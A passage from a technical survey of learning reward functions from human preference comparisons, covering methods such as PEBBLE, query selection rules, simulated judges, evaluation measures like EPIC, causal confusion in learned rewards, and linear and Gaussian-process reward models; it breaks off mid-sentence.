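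Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the value function, which the agent still has to relearn. Off-policy learning is also not always better. Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores of their off-policy agent with those of the on-policy agent from 2017:

| Game | Off-policy, 6,800 labels | On-policy, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
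| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The table shows that the loop works with very different kinds of agent, and that the choice of agent can matter more than a thousand extra labels. It doesn't isolate the effect of reusing experience, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

### Giving the judge something to compare

An untrained agent mostly twitches. Clips of it are hard to judge and tell the reward network little. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration in which nobody gives any labels. For 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes of the walking and running tasks, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited before:

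$$r^{\text{int}}(\mathbf{s}) = \log \lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}^{(k)} \rVert.$$

Here $\mathbf{s}^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer, so the reward is high where the buffer holds few similar states. The agent learns to move in varied ways, so the behaviours the judge first compares differ visibly.

After that, the agent learns from the reward network, and the judge answers a batch of questions at regular intervals. With a budget of 1,400 labels for the running robot, for example, the judge answers 140 questions every 20,000 steps. On three walking and running tasks, Lee and colleagues found that 1,400 simulated labels were enough for PEBBLE to match the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. They also reimplemented the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels it performed worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward.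 Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fair because one algorithm may be better than the other whatever the source of its rewards.

Exploration before labelling improved PEBBLE further on the four-legged robot and improved the on-policy method on two of the three tasks. PEBBLE benefits more because the exploratory steps stay in its buffer, where the agent can learn from them again once they have rewards.

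Six tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, needed far more labels. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in all six, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels. Human judges would need about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume.

The human trials were much smaller. Lee and colleagues acted as the judges themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. The 2017 work used 900 comparisons, but the difference is hard to interpret because the simulators differed and neither group measured how good the flips were. A trial with a two-legged robot was more useful. When trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the robot got the maximum score while walking on only one leg, but with 200 human answers it learned to walk on both.

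An agent that explores for its own sake may never reach the parts of a hard task that matter. Ibarz and colleagues found that preferences alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random play rarely scores a point. No method of choosing which clips to compare can help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. They therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player, so that the earliest clips already showed competent play. On Qbert, an agent with these recordings and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. This works only where someone can demonstrate the task, a limitation that comparisons were meant to remove.

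### Agents that plan with a model

A *model-based* agent learns a *dynamics model*, separate from the reward, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses this model to simulate possible actions before choosing one. When the reward changes, the dynamics model stays as accurate as before, and the agent uses the new reward in its next decision. A *model-free* agent has no dynamics model, so it has to relearn its policy or value function from experience.

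Bewley and colleagues' aircraft agent is model-based. It plans by searching over simulated action sequences ten steps long, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. On the Follow task, the group replaced it with the model-free algorithm that PEBBLE uses, which needed about 50,000 flights to do as well as the model-based agent had done with 200.

That ratio leaves out the data used to train the dynamics model. Before any reward learning began, Bewley and colleagues trained it on 100,000 steps of random flying, the equivalent of 5,000 flights. Including those, the model-based agent used about 104,000 steps and the model-free agent about a million, so the saving is closer to tenfold. The random steps needed no judge, and a group could reuse them for other tasks with the same aircraft. But random flying was enough only because of the simulator's particular dynamics. A walking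 robot that moved at random would fall over and collect hardly any data about walking.

Both agents used 1,000 labels, but the model-based agent needed fewer flights and less of the judge's time. Planning is slow, so 200 model-based flights took as long as 1,000 model-free flights, between 25 and 60 minutes. The full 50,000 model-free flights took nine hours, and a pilot acting as the judge would have spent most of that time waiting several minutes for each new batch of comparisons.

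### Choosing which pairs to show

If labels are expensive, it seems wasteful to choose pairs at random. Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer would most improve the agent's eventual behaviour. Calculating this would mean working out what the agent would learn after each possible answer, which is far too much computation, so researchers use simpler rules:

- **Uniform sampling** draws pairs at random.
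- **Ensemble disagreement** has several reward networks predict the answer and picks pairs on which their predictions differ most.
- **Entropy sampling** picks pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a judge will prefer clip A to clip B as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The estimates differ widely and average 0.5, so both disagreement sampling and entropy sampling would favour the pair. If all three networks give 0.5 for another pair, entropy sampling, applied to the average, rates it just as highly, but disagreement sampling would skip it. The networks may agree because the two clips are practically identical, in which case the judge's answer would be random.

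The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks is weak. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most, but this made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found the method no better than uniform sampling, and training several networks slowed the reward updates, so they went back to random pairs. Bewley and colleagues also paired at random and considered the results satisfactory.

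Lee and colleagues had more success with disagreement and entropy sampling, which both beat uniform sampling on the four-legged robot and generally did better on the harder robot-arm tasks. The two methods made little difference on the two simpler walking and running tasks or on the easiest arm tasks. Careful selection therefore seems to help mainly when the task is hard enough for random questions to miss something.

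The failures may occur because these rules try to improve the reward model everywhere, while the agent needs it to be accurate only near its own behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why supposedly informative questions often do little for the agent. They instead pick clips that match the current policy and change which past steps the agent learns from, and they report substantial savings in both labels and experience.

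The opposite danger is asking the judge about too narrow a range of behaviour. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) note that the method of Hu and colleagues, which they regard as the strongest at the time, draws random pairs from a single agent that only pursues the current reward. In a simple navigation task, that agent settled in a mediocre region and was still there after 20 answers from the judge. All its clips came from that region, so the judge never had a chance to prefer anything else.

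Driss and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble would keep the behaviour varied. They gave each of several agents its own reward network, but the networks turned out so similar that the agents performed much like a single one. This may help explain why disagreement sampling has worked poorly. If the networks make the same mistakes, their disagreement is a poor guide to what the reward model has yet to learn.

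### Results from 2025 and 2026

As a remedy, Driss and colleagues propose training three agents on one shared reward network. One agent only maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states from which a separate network can identify which agent is acting. They get the bonus only while their return stays above 90% of the first agent's.

With a perfect simulated judge, this method did about as well as Hu and colleagues' method on walking and running tasks. It did better when the judge answered at random on pairs whose returns were within 10% of each other. With that judge, it scored about 750 on a two-legged walking task, compared with about 400 for Hu and colleagues' method and 350 for PEBBLE. Varied agents produce pairs that are easier to tell apart, so more of the labels are correct. The results were less consistent with very few labels. In a maze, the three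 agents did worst of all the methods with 8 labels and best with 20.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the claims about planning under harder conditions. This model-based method learns the reward network, the dynamics model and the value function from scratch, without the practice data that the aircraft agent had. Its planner adds a bonus for actions whose consequences or rewards are uncertain, and when asking for preferences it favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten robot-arm tasks with simulated labels, its success rate averaged over training was 76%, compared with 61% and 62% for two model-free methods.

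Planning alone did not produce that gain, since a version without the bonuses or the new way of choosing questions averaged 63%, barely above the model-free methods. When Nabail and colleagues removed the components one at a time, the average fell to 69% without the new question selection and to 70% without the bonus for uncertain dynamics. Removing the bonus for uncertain rewards had little effect, leaving the average at 75.5%. Results varied widely between tasks and runs, but the averages suggest that much of the saving in the aircraft experiments came from having an accurate dynamics model before reward learning began.

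*SENIOR* (2025) likewise combines a new rule for choosing clips with guided exploration and keeps PEBBLE's exploratory start. On a simulated door-locking task, it succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

Nearly all of this work changes the methods around the reward model rather than the model itself. Driss et al. and Nabail et al. both fit the Bradley–Terry model by minimising cross-entropy, though Driss et al. discount later rewards within a clip. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes feedback from large pretrained models, uses PEBBLE with the usual ensemble, relabelling and disagreement sampling. *PrefO2O* (2026), which transfers preferences learned from stored data to an agent that is still learning, also sums the rewards over a clip and minimises the same cross-entropy loss.

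*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reviews online methods, including one that filters out the judge's answers that are likely to be wrong and another that brings the predicted rewards of two clips closer together when the judge calls them equal.

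## How a learned reward is tested, and what a good fit can hide

Researchers can't observe the reward function a human judge has in mind, so experiments with people can show whether an agent's behaviour looks right, but not how far the learned reward is from the true one. An oracle, a program that states preferences based on a known reward function, makes that comparison possible. Its answers are instant and free, so researchers can repeat each experiment many times. The drawback is that, unlike a human judge, an ordinary oracle never gets tired, distracted or confused.

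### Simulated judges with human failings

B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, gives the oracle some of these failings. In its general form, the judge prefers clip A to clip B, each $H$ steps long, with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A - \sum_{t} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\right]\right)},$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. Here $\beta$ is a *rationality constant*, the inverse of the temperature. A judge with an infinite $\beta$ never errs, and one with a $\beta$ of zero flips a coin. Bewley and colleagues use the same letter for the temperature itself, so their judge with $\beta = 0$ is the perfect one. If $\gamma$ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones.

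The benchmark has six judges:

- The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher return.
- The noisy judge has a rationality constant of 1. It errs 38% of the time when the returns differ by 0.5, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.
- The mistaken judge gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, however obvious the right one is.
- The myopic judge has a $\gamma$ of 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.
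- The skipping judge refuses to compare two clips if both are poor.
- The indifferent judge calls two clips equal if their returns are close.

For the last two judges, "poor" and "close" mean less than a tenth of the agent's current average reward over a clip of that length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 on-policy method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping judge and the indifferent judge, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent judges were more useful than the oracle. This may be because the oracle must pick a winner even when two clips are practically equal, so the network is trained to fit a difference that hardly matters.

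Wrong answers did less harm in the aircraft experiments. Bewley and colleagues raised the temperature of their oracle and found no large drop in performance until the oracle gave wrong answers about 20% of the time. Errors of this kind fall mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm, but so do the errors of B-Pref's noisy judge. The hand-picked features and the planning agent may also have helped.

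Human error rates vary much more than a fixed 10% suggests. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compared human labels with the reward functions built into standard tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the built-in reward on 73% of pairs for a simulated running robot and 64% for a hopping one. The two researchers judged clips of a robot arm themselves. They called 13% to 18% of pairs ties and agreed with the built-in reward on about 97% of the rest. Some of the crowd's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the formula, such as preferring a run that looks natural to one that is slightly faster.

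### Scoring the trained agent

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's true return. To make tasks comparable, Lee and colleagues divide this return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and call the result the *normalised return*. The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. In Follow, where returns are negative, an agent that earns −1,000 when the agent trained on the true reward earns −900 would score 1.11 and wrongly appear to be the better of the two.

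Bewley and colleagues avoid this problem with the *oracle regret ratio* (ORR):

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $G$ is the average true return of an agent. The first agent uses the oracle's reward, the second uses the learned reward, and the third acts at random. If their returns are −900, −1,000 and −2,900, the ORR is 100/2,000, or 0.05, so the second agent loses 5% of the first agent's advantage over random flying. The ratio is negative if the learned reward produces the better agent, which happened in some of the aircraft runs. Bewley and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learned reward gives more helpful guidance along the way.

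The ORR depends heavily on how bad random behaviour is. If random flying had earned −8,900 instead, an agent could lose 400 and still have an ORR of 0.05. Small values are therefore easier to get in tasks where random actions score very badly.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness that both measures also share. A good reward gets a bad score if the agent fails to learn from it, and a bad reward can get a good score by luck. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the network ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent that can reach A will go there and look perfectly trained. If it later can't reach A, it will choose C, the worst outcome.

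### Scoring the reward function itself

Other measures compare the learned reward with the true one without training an agent. The simplest is the share of preferences predicted correctly, which is 1 minus the average 0-1 loss. It needs only preference labels, so it is the only common measure that still works when a person provides the labels and the true reward is unknown.

This share depends on how hard the pairs are. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that robot reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, tested three general-purpose models that score robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% on tool use, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A test set full of easy pairs would have hidden this drop. Labelling errors also affect the share. Even the true reward function would agree with the mistaken judge's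 labels only 90% of the time.

*Kendall's rank correlation* compares two complete rankings of the same trajectories. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer a ranking measure to training policies, partly because training takes a lot of computation in their tasks and partly because a ranking measure covers all the trajectories, not just those ranked highest.

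An agent's behaviour depends mainly on what the reward ranks highest. Suppose a learned reward orders 19 of 20 flights correctly but puts the worst flight first. It gets 171 of the 190 pairs right, so its accuracy is 90% and its rank correlation is 0.8. An agent that maximises this reward will try to reproduce the worst flight.

A third option is to correlate the learned and true rewards step by step. This ignores differences in scale and zero point, but it can miss small errors that add up because they all go in the same direction. Suppose true rewards range from −60 to −2, and the network overrates every step flown at high thrust by 0.2. The correlation stays close to 1, but a 20-step flight at high thrust gains 4, enough to rank above a flight whose true total is 3 higher. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of agents with several objectives, therefore reports how well the learned reward ranks both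 whole trajectories and single steps.

### Why the test data should be the same for every model

Testing each reward model on the behaviour of the agent trained with it gives results that are not comparable, because the correlation between predicted and true returns depends on how much the agent's returns vary. Suppose two reward models predict returns with the same typical error of 50. One has produced a skilled agent whose flights differ in true return by only about 10, and the other an erratic agent whose flights differ by about 600. If the errors are independent of the true returns, the correlation is 0.20 for the first model and 0.997 for the second, so the model that produced the better agent looks far worse.

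Bewley and colleagues instead tested all the models for a given task on the same dataset. They built it by recording agents that used the oracle's reward, and randomised some of the actions to get a wider range of flights. Sharing a dataset makes the comparison fairer, but the data won't contain the strange behaviour that an agent might discover by exploiting one of the reward models.

### The EPIC distance

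Potential shaping complicates any direct comparison, because it changes the reward at every step without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance to ignore it. They first convert each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

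Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping raises the number assigned to $s'$ by 5, the first term goes up by $5\gamma$ and the second goes down by the same amount, so the standard form doesn't change. The other two terms cancel the shaping at $s$ and any constant.

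The second stage takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. It can reveal differences that don't show in a trained agent's behavior. In one small grid, two reward functions lead to the same route as long as every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a longer route away from a cliff worthwhile.

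In a maze task, a reward network trained on preferences had a distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, depending on the coverage distribution. Agents trained on it earned −5.6, while agents trained on the true reward earned −5.2. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 to 0.93, and agents trained on them earned about −27 and −31.

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function to defeat the measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 over transitions from random behaviour and practically zero over an expert's transitions, yet agents trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40, exposing the flaw, only when the coverage distribution mixed expert and random behaviour, so that some trajectories got past the wall and then wandered.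 They prove that a small distance limits the regret of the resulting policy, but only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that policy makes, which nobody knows before training.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the network on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are inaccurate. In the aircraft simulator, these transitions would include a jet jumping across the sky in one second. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance under EPIC, or any measure built like it, does not guarantee low regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

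| Measure | Value for the true reward | Value for an uninformative reward | Requires a trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences predicted | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Normalised return | 1 | Varies by task | Yes |
| Oracle regret ratio | 0 | About 1 | Yes |
| Step-by-step correlation | 1 | 0 | No |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 1 | 0 | No |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.71 | No |

### Causal confusion

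Tien and colleagues showed that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the behaviour it produces. They took an expert agent for each task, replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories. An error-free oracle labelled every possible pair, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward network to each set, tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, and used it to train agents.

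| Task | Labels | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a point | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 83% |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
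| | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

More labels improved accuracy every time but substantially helped the agents only in the feeding task. The label count is also an inflated measure of how much the data grew, since the largest set has 67 times as many labels as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories.

Poor training of the agents doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the new agent scored 45.0 under the learned reward and an agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4, so the new agent was very good at what the network rewarded. The same comparison can also show that the reward model isn't at fault. With 52,326 labels on a simulated running robot, the agent trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward and the new agent scored 191. The learned reward ranked the two correctly, and the new agent had failed to learn.

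The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, faster rotation correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. That weight hardly affects predictions at usual speeds, but an agent can spin far faster than anything in the data, and then even a small weight produces a huge reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Most training trajectories approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. This difference falls towards zero as the spoon approaches from the front, then becomes increasingly negative after the spoon passes the mouth, so the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves away.

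### What makes the confusion worse

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these irrelevant inputs, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the network needs.

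Missing inputs did as much damage. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the same information, so the damage was to the reward model. In the scratching task, the reward model had the raw measurements it needed but didn't learn from them what counts as a scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added that as a feature.

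A larger network did not reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared their usual network, with layers of 128 and 64 units, with one that had three layers of 256, the size used in PEBBLE and the aircraft baseline. On behaviour like that in the training data, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward, with an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233. On the behaviour of the agents trained with each network, it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. These distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0 for the larger network and 0.28 for the usual one.

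Label noise had a similar effect. In some cases, networks trained on a noisy judge's answers matched or exceeded the test accuracy of networks trained on perfect answers, but produced far worse agents. One network with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse agent than another with 98.5%.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first used a second network to detect behaviour unlike the training data and penalised the agent for it. The agent learned to exploit that network too, and performed even worse. The second was online learning, in which they added ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds and labelled all the new pairs. Test error stayed low, but the agent still performed poorly. They describe this second test as preliminary, and its result seems to conflict with other evidence that fresh labels help, such as the Pong agent that failed when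 all its labels came from the start of training.

### A bound on regret, and what it assumes

Statistical theory offers a more encouraging result under stricter conditions. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, consider a program that picks the action with the highest learned reward in each state. Its regret is the average true reward it loses by not picking the best action. If $E$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward, they prove that

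$$\text{regret} \le c\,E^{1/3}$$

for some constant $c$. The bound becomes tighter if people's preferences are clear-cut:

$$\text{regret} \le c\,E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how rarely the best action is nearly tied with another. More precisely, the share of states in which the best action's chance of winning a comparison is within $t$ of 0.5 must be at most proportional to $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without this condition, 0.03 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and close to 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. An error in the reward matters only if it changes which action ranks first, and small errors can't do that where the best action leads by a wide margin.

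Luo and colleagues then bound the error itself for a deep network trained on $N$ labels. With $d$ input features and a true reward of smoothness $k$ (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it), the regret shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-\frac{k}{(d+2k)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is slow. With ten features and a smoothness of 2, halving the bound takes about two million times as many labels without the condition, 16,000 times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and about 128 times as many as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The network sizes in the theorem are also impractical. For this case and 16,384 labels, the formulas give a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep.

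Ordinary networks did much better than this in the researchers' simulations, which had ten features and two actions. Regret fell and then rose as networks grew, but a wide range of sizes came close to the minimum. When the researchers made some of the comparisons nearly random, regret increased and varied more between runs.

The theorem covers comparisons of two actions in the same state, and Luo and colleagues leave comparisons of trajectories to future work. It also requires enough comparisons to link all the actions and a bounded, smooth reward, which rules out a sudden penalty like the one for flying below 50 in Chase. Most importantly, it assumes that the program encounters the same distribution of states in use as in the training data. A robot that learns to spin leaves that distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to the failures that Tien and colleagues found.

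### Whether accuracy predicts good behaviour

Recent experiments on control tasks have produced conflicting results about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting agent. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward networks in ten environments on six kinds of simulated feedback, including comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, with 10,000 pieces of each kind. They found no strong relation between a learned reward's correlation with the true reward and the return of the agent trained on the learned reward. For a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation was high, but the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

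Two other studies found that agents generally performed better when their reward models were more accurate. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds information about the strength of each preference to the usual training. In three simulated robot tasks and a driving task, with 4,000 training comparisons each, this generally improved both the accuracy of the reward models and the performance of the agents. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models that judge robot videos and the performance of agents trained with them. It measures accuracy by the average error in the predicted score, not by the share of pairs ranked correctly.

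These findings are compatible if accuracy mainly separates poor reward models from decent ones. Among models that all predict well, accuracy matters less than how they score behaviour outside the test set and how hard the agent searches for such behaviour.

Bakshi and Bose varied the intensity of the search directly. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, generates 256 random variations on its next 20 actions, and averages them, giving more weight to those with a higher learned return. One setting controls whether the weights are nearly equal or go almost entirely to the top-scoring variation. The planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so errors in a learned dynamics model could not explain the findings.

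The reward models predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly, but searching harder often made the robot perform worse. With 500 simulated labels, the true return on a task where an arm slides a plate fell from 950 with gentle search to 436 with hard search. With 2,000 labels, it fell from 977 to 319. On a drawer-opening task, however, the larger dataset stopped hard search from hurting performance. With 300 labels from one of the researchers, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none with harder search. The imitating policy, which used no search, opened it in every trial.

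Their analysis explains why held-out accuracy is a poor guide. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ variations, the learned reward can overstate the true gain by at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across those variations. The square root is about 1.7 for the best 64 of 256 and about 16 for the single best. Held-out labels measure errors on recorded behaviour, whereas $\sigma_e$ depends on errors across slightly different plans from one starting point, which may be much harder to tell apart.

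Bakshi and Bose measured the reward model's errors on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and limited the search accordingly. This was the safest remedy they tested, and it kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. It also restricted the search too much where searching would have helped, and it can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs. Labelling the planner's own trajectories and retraining the reward model on them helped more than any other change.

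## Linear models, Gaussian processes and decision trees as alternatives

Tien and colleagues' reward network contained a small bonus for speed that made their reaching robot spin. Nobody could have found this bonus by reading the network's 12,300 weights, but in a linear reward function it would have been a single number labeled "speed".

A *structured reward model* has a form that restricts the rewards it can represent, but makes it easier to read, reduces the number of labels it needs, or provides a measure of uncertainty. Linear functions and small decision trees are readable. A Gaussian process scores a trajectory by its similarity to trajectories that a person has already compared. It is hardly more readable than a neural network, but it gives an error bar for every score.

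### Linear rewards with a distribution over the weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned how a simulated car should drive from choices between pairs of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, build on the same method. The score of a trajectory is

$$R(\xi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(\xi),$$

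where $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ lists features of the whole trajectory, such as the average speed or the smallest distance to another car. Gradient descent would produce one set of weights $\mathbf{w}$. This method instead keeps a probability distribution $p(\mathbf{w})$ over all the possible weights and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer. If $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ is the difference between the features of A and those of B, and the person chooses A, the new distribution is

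$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid A \succ B) \propto \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi})}\; p(\mathbf{w}).$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability at a temperature of 1.

Suppose there are two features, smoothness and speed, and three equally likely sets of weights: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Trajectory A scores 2 higher than B on smoothness and 1 lower on speed. Under the three sets of weights, the probabilities that the person chooses A are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.60. If the person chooses A, the probabilities of the three sets become about 50%, 15% and 34%. This answer makes it unlikely that the person cares only about speed, but it hardly separates the other two possibilities.

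Bıyık and Sadigh limit the weight vector to a length of at most 1, which stops the reward scale from growing indefinitely when the judge is consistent. Within this limit, a shorter vector represents a noisier judge. The limit also makes the units of the features matter. If two trajectories' feature vectors are a distance of 2 apart, no permitted weights can give either trajectory more than about a 0.88 probability of being chosen.

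The distribution has no simple formula, so the program represents it by random samples. It draws them with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the probability is high. To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the fraction in the update with $\min(1, \exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}))$. This multiplies the probability of any weights that agree with the answer by 1 and reduces the rest. In the example, it would treat (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as equally good explanations.

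### Choosing questions for a linear reward

When a reward model has only a few weights to learn, a program can feasibly compute which question would teach it the most. Sadigh and colleagues' program generated pairs of trajectories so that either answer would remove as much probability as possible from the distribution over possible weights, a criterion called *volume removal*. In simulated driving, this method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that either did not select their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

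The criterion has a strange flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the person two identical trajectories is an optimal question by this standard. Every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer appears to remove half of the total. But it removes half from every set of weights alike, and the program learns nothing. They conclude that volume removal worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck at some other question that was only locally best. (The proof needs the two answers' probabilities to add up to 1. If the program chose its questions with the faster formula above, identical trajectories would remove nothing.)

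A less extreme version of the problem is a question that splits the possibilities neatly but that nobody can answer. If a robot arm might move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal favours asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues therefore choose the question with the largest *information gain*:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \mathbf{w})\big].$$

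$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of the answer in bits. The first term is high if the program can't predict the answer, and the second is high if the answer would be uncertain even if the person's preferences were known. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the person would almost certainly choose A under half of the possible weights and B under the other half, the terms are about 1 and 0 bits, so the gain is about 1 bit.

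This criterion takes about as much computation as volume removal, but in simulations it led to faster learning, and users found its questions easier. The program picks one question at a time without planning ahead. Ignoring sampling errors, it needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible sequence to get 95% of the information that sequence would give. The researchers also derived a rule for stopping once the expected information is worth less than the person's time.

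Choosing each question still takes a while, and the person has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh shorten the wait by generating questions in batches, but this requires more questions overall. Taking the highest-scoring candidates would fill a batch with near-duplicates. One of their methods avoids this by repeatedly finding the two most similar candidates and discarding the less informative one until the batch is the right size.

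### Where a linear reward breaks

A linear reward is always highest at an extreme value of each feature. It can represent a person's preference for a moderate speed only if someone has supplied a feature such as "distance from 30 mph". The same is true of the ideal distance of 20 in Chase.

A reward based on features of a whole trajectory can express quantities that a sum of step rewards can't, such as the closest approach to another car. But it gives the agent no score for individual steps, so the agent has to search over complete trajectories or learn from a single number at the end.

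### Gaussian-process rewards

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, kept the hand-written trajectory features but dropped the assumption that the reward is linear in them. They assume only that similar trajectories have similar scores. A *Gaussian process* makes this precise by treating the scores of any set of trajectories as draws from a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance of each pair of scores. If $\Psi_i$ is the feature vector of trajectory $i$, their kernel is

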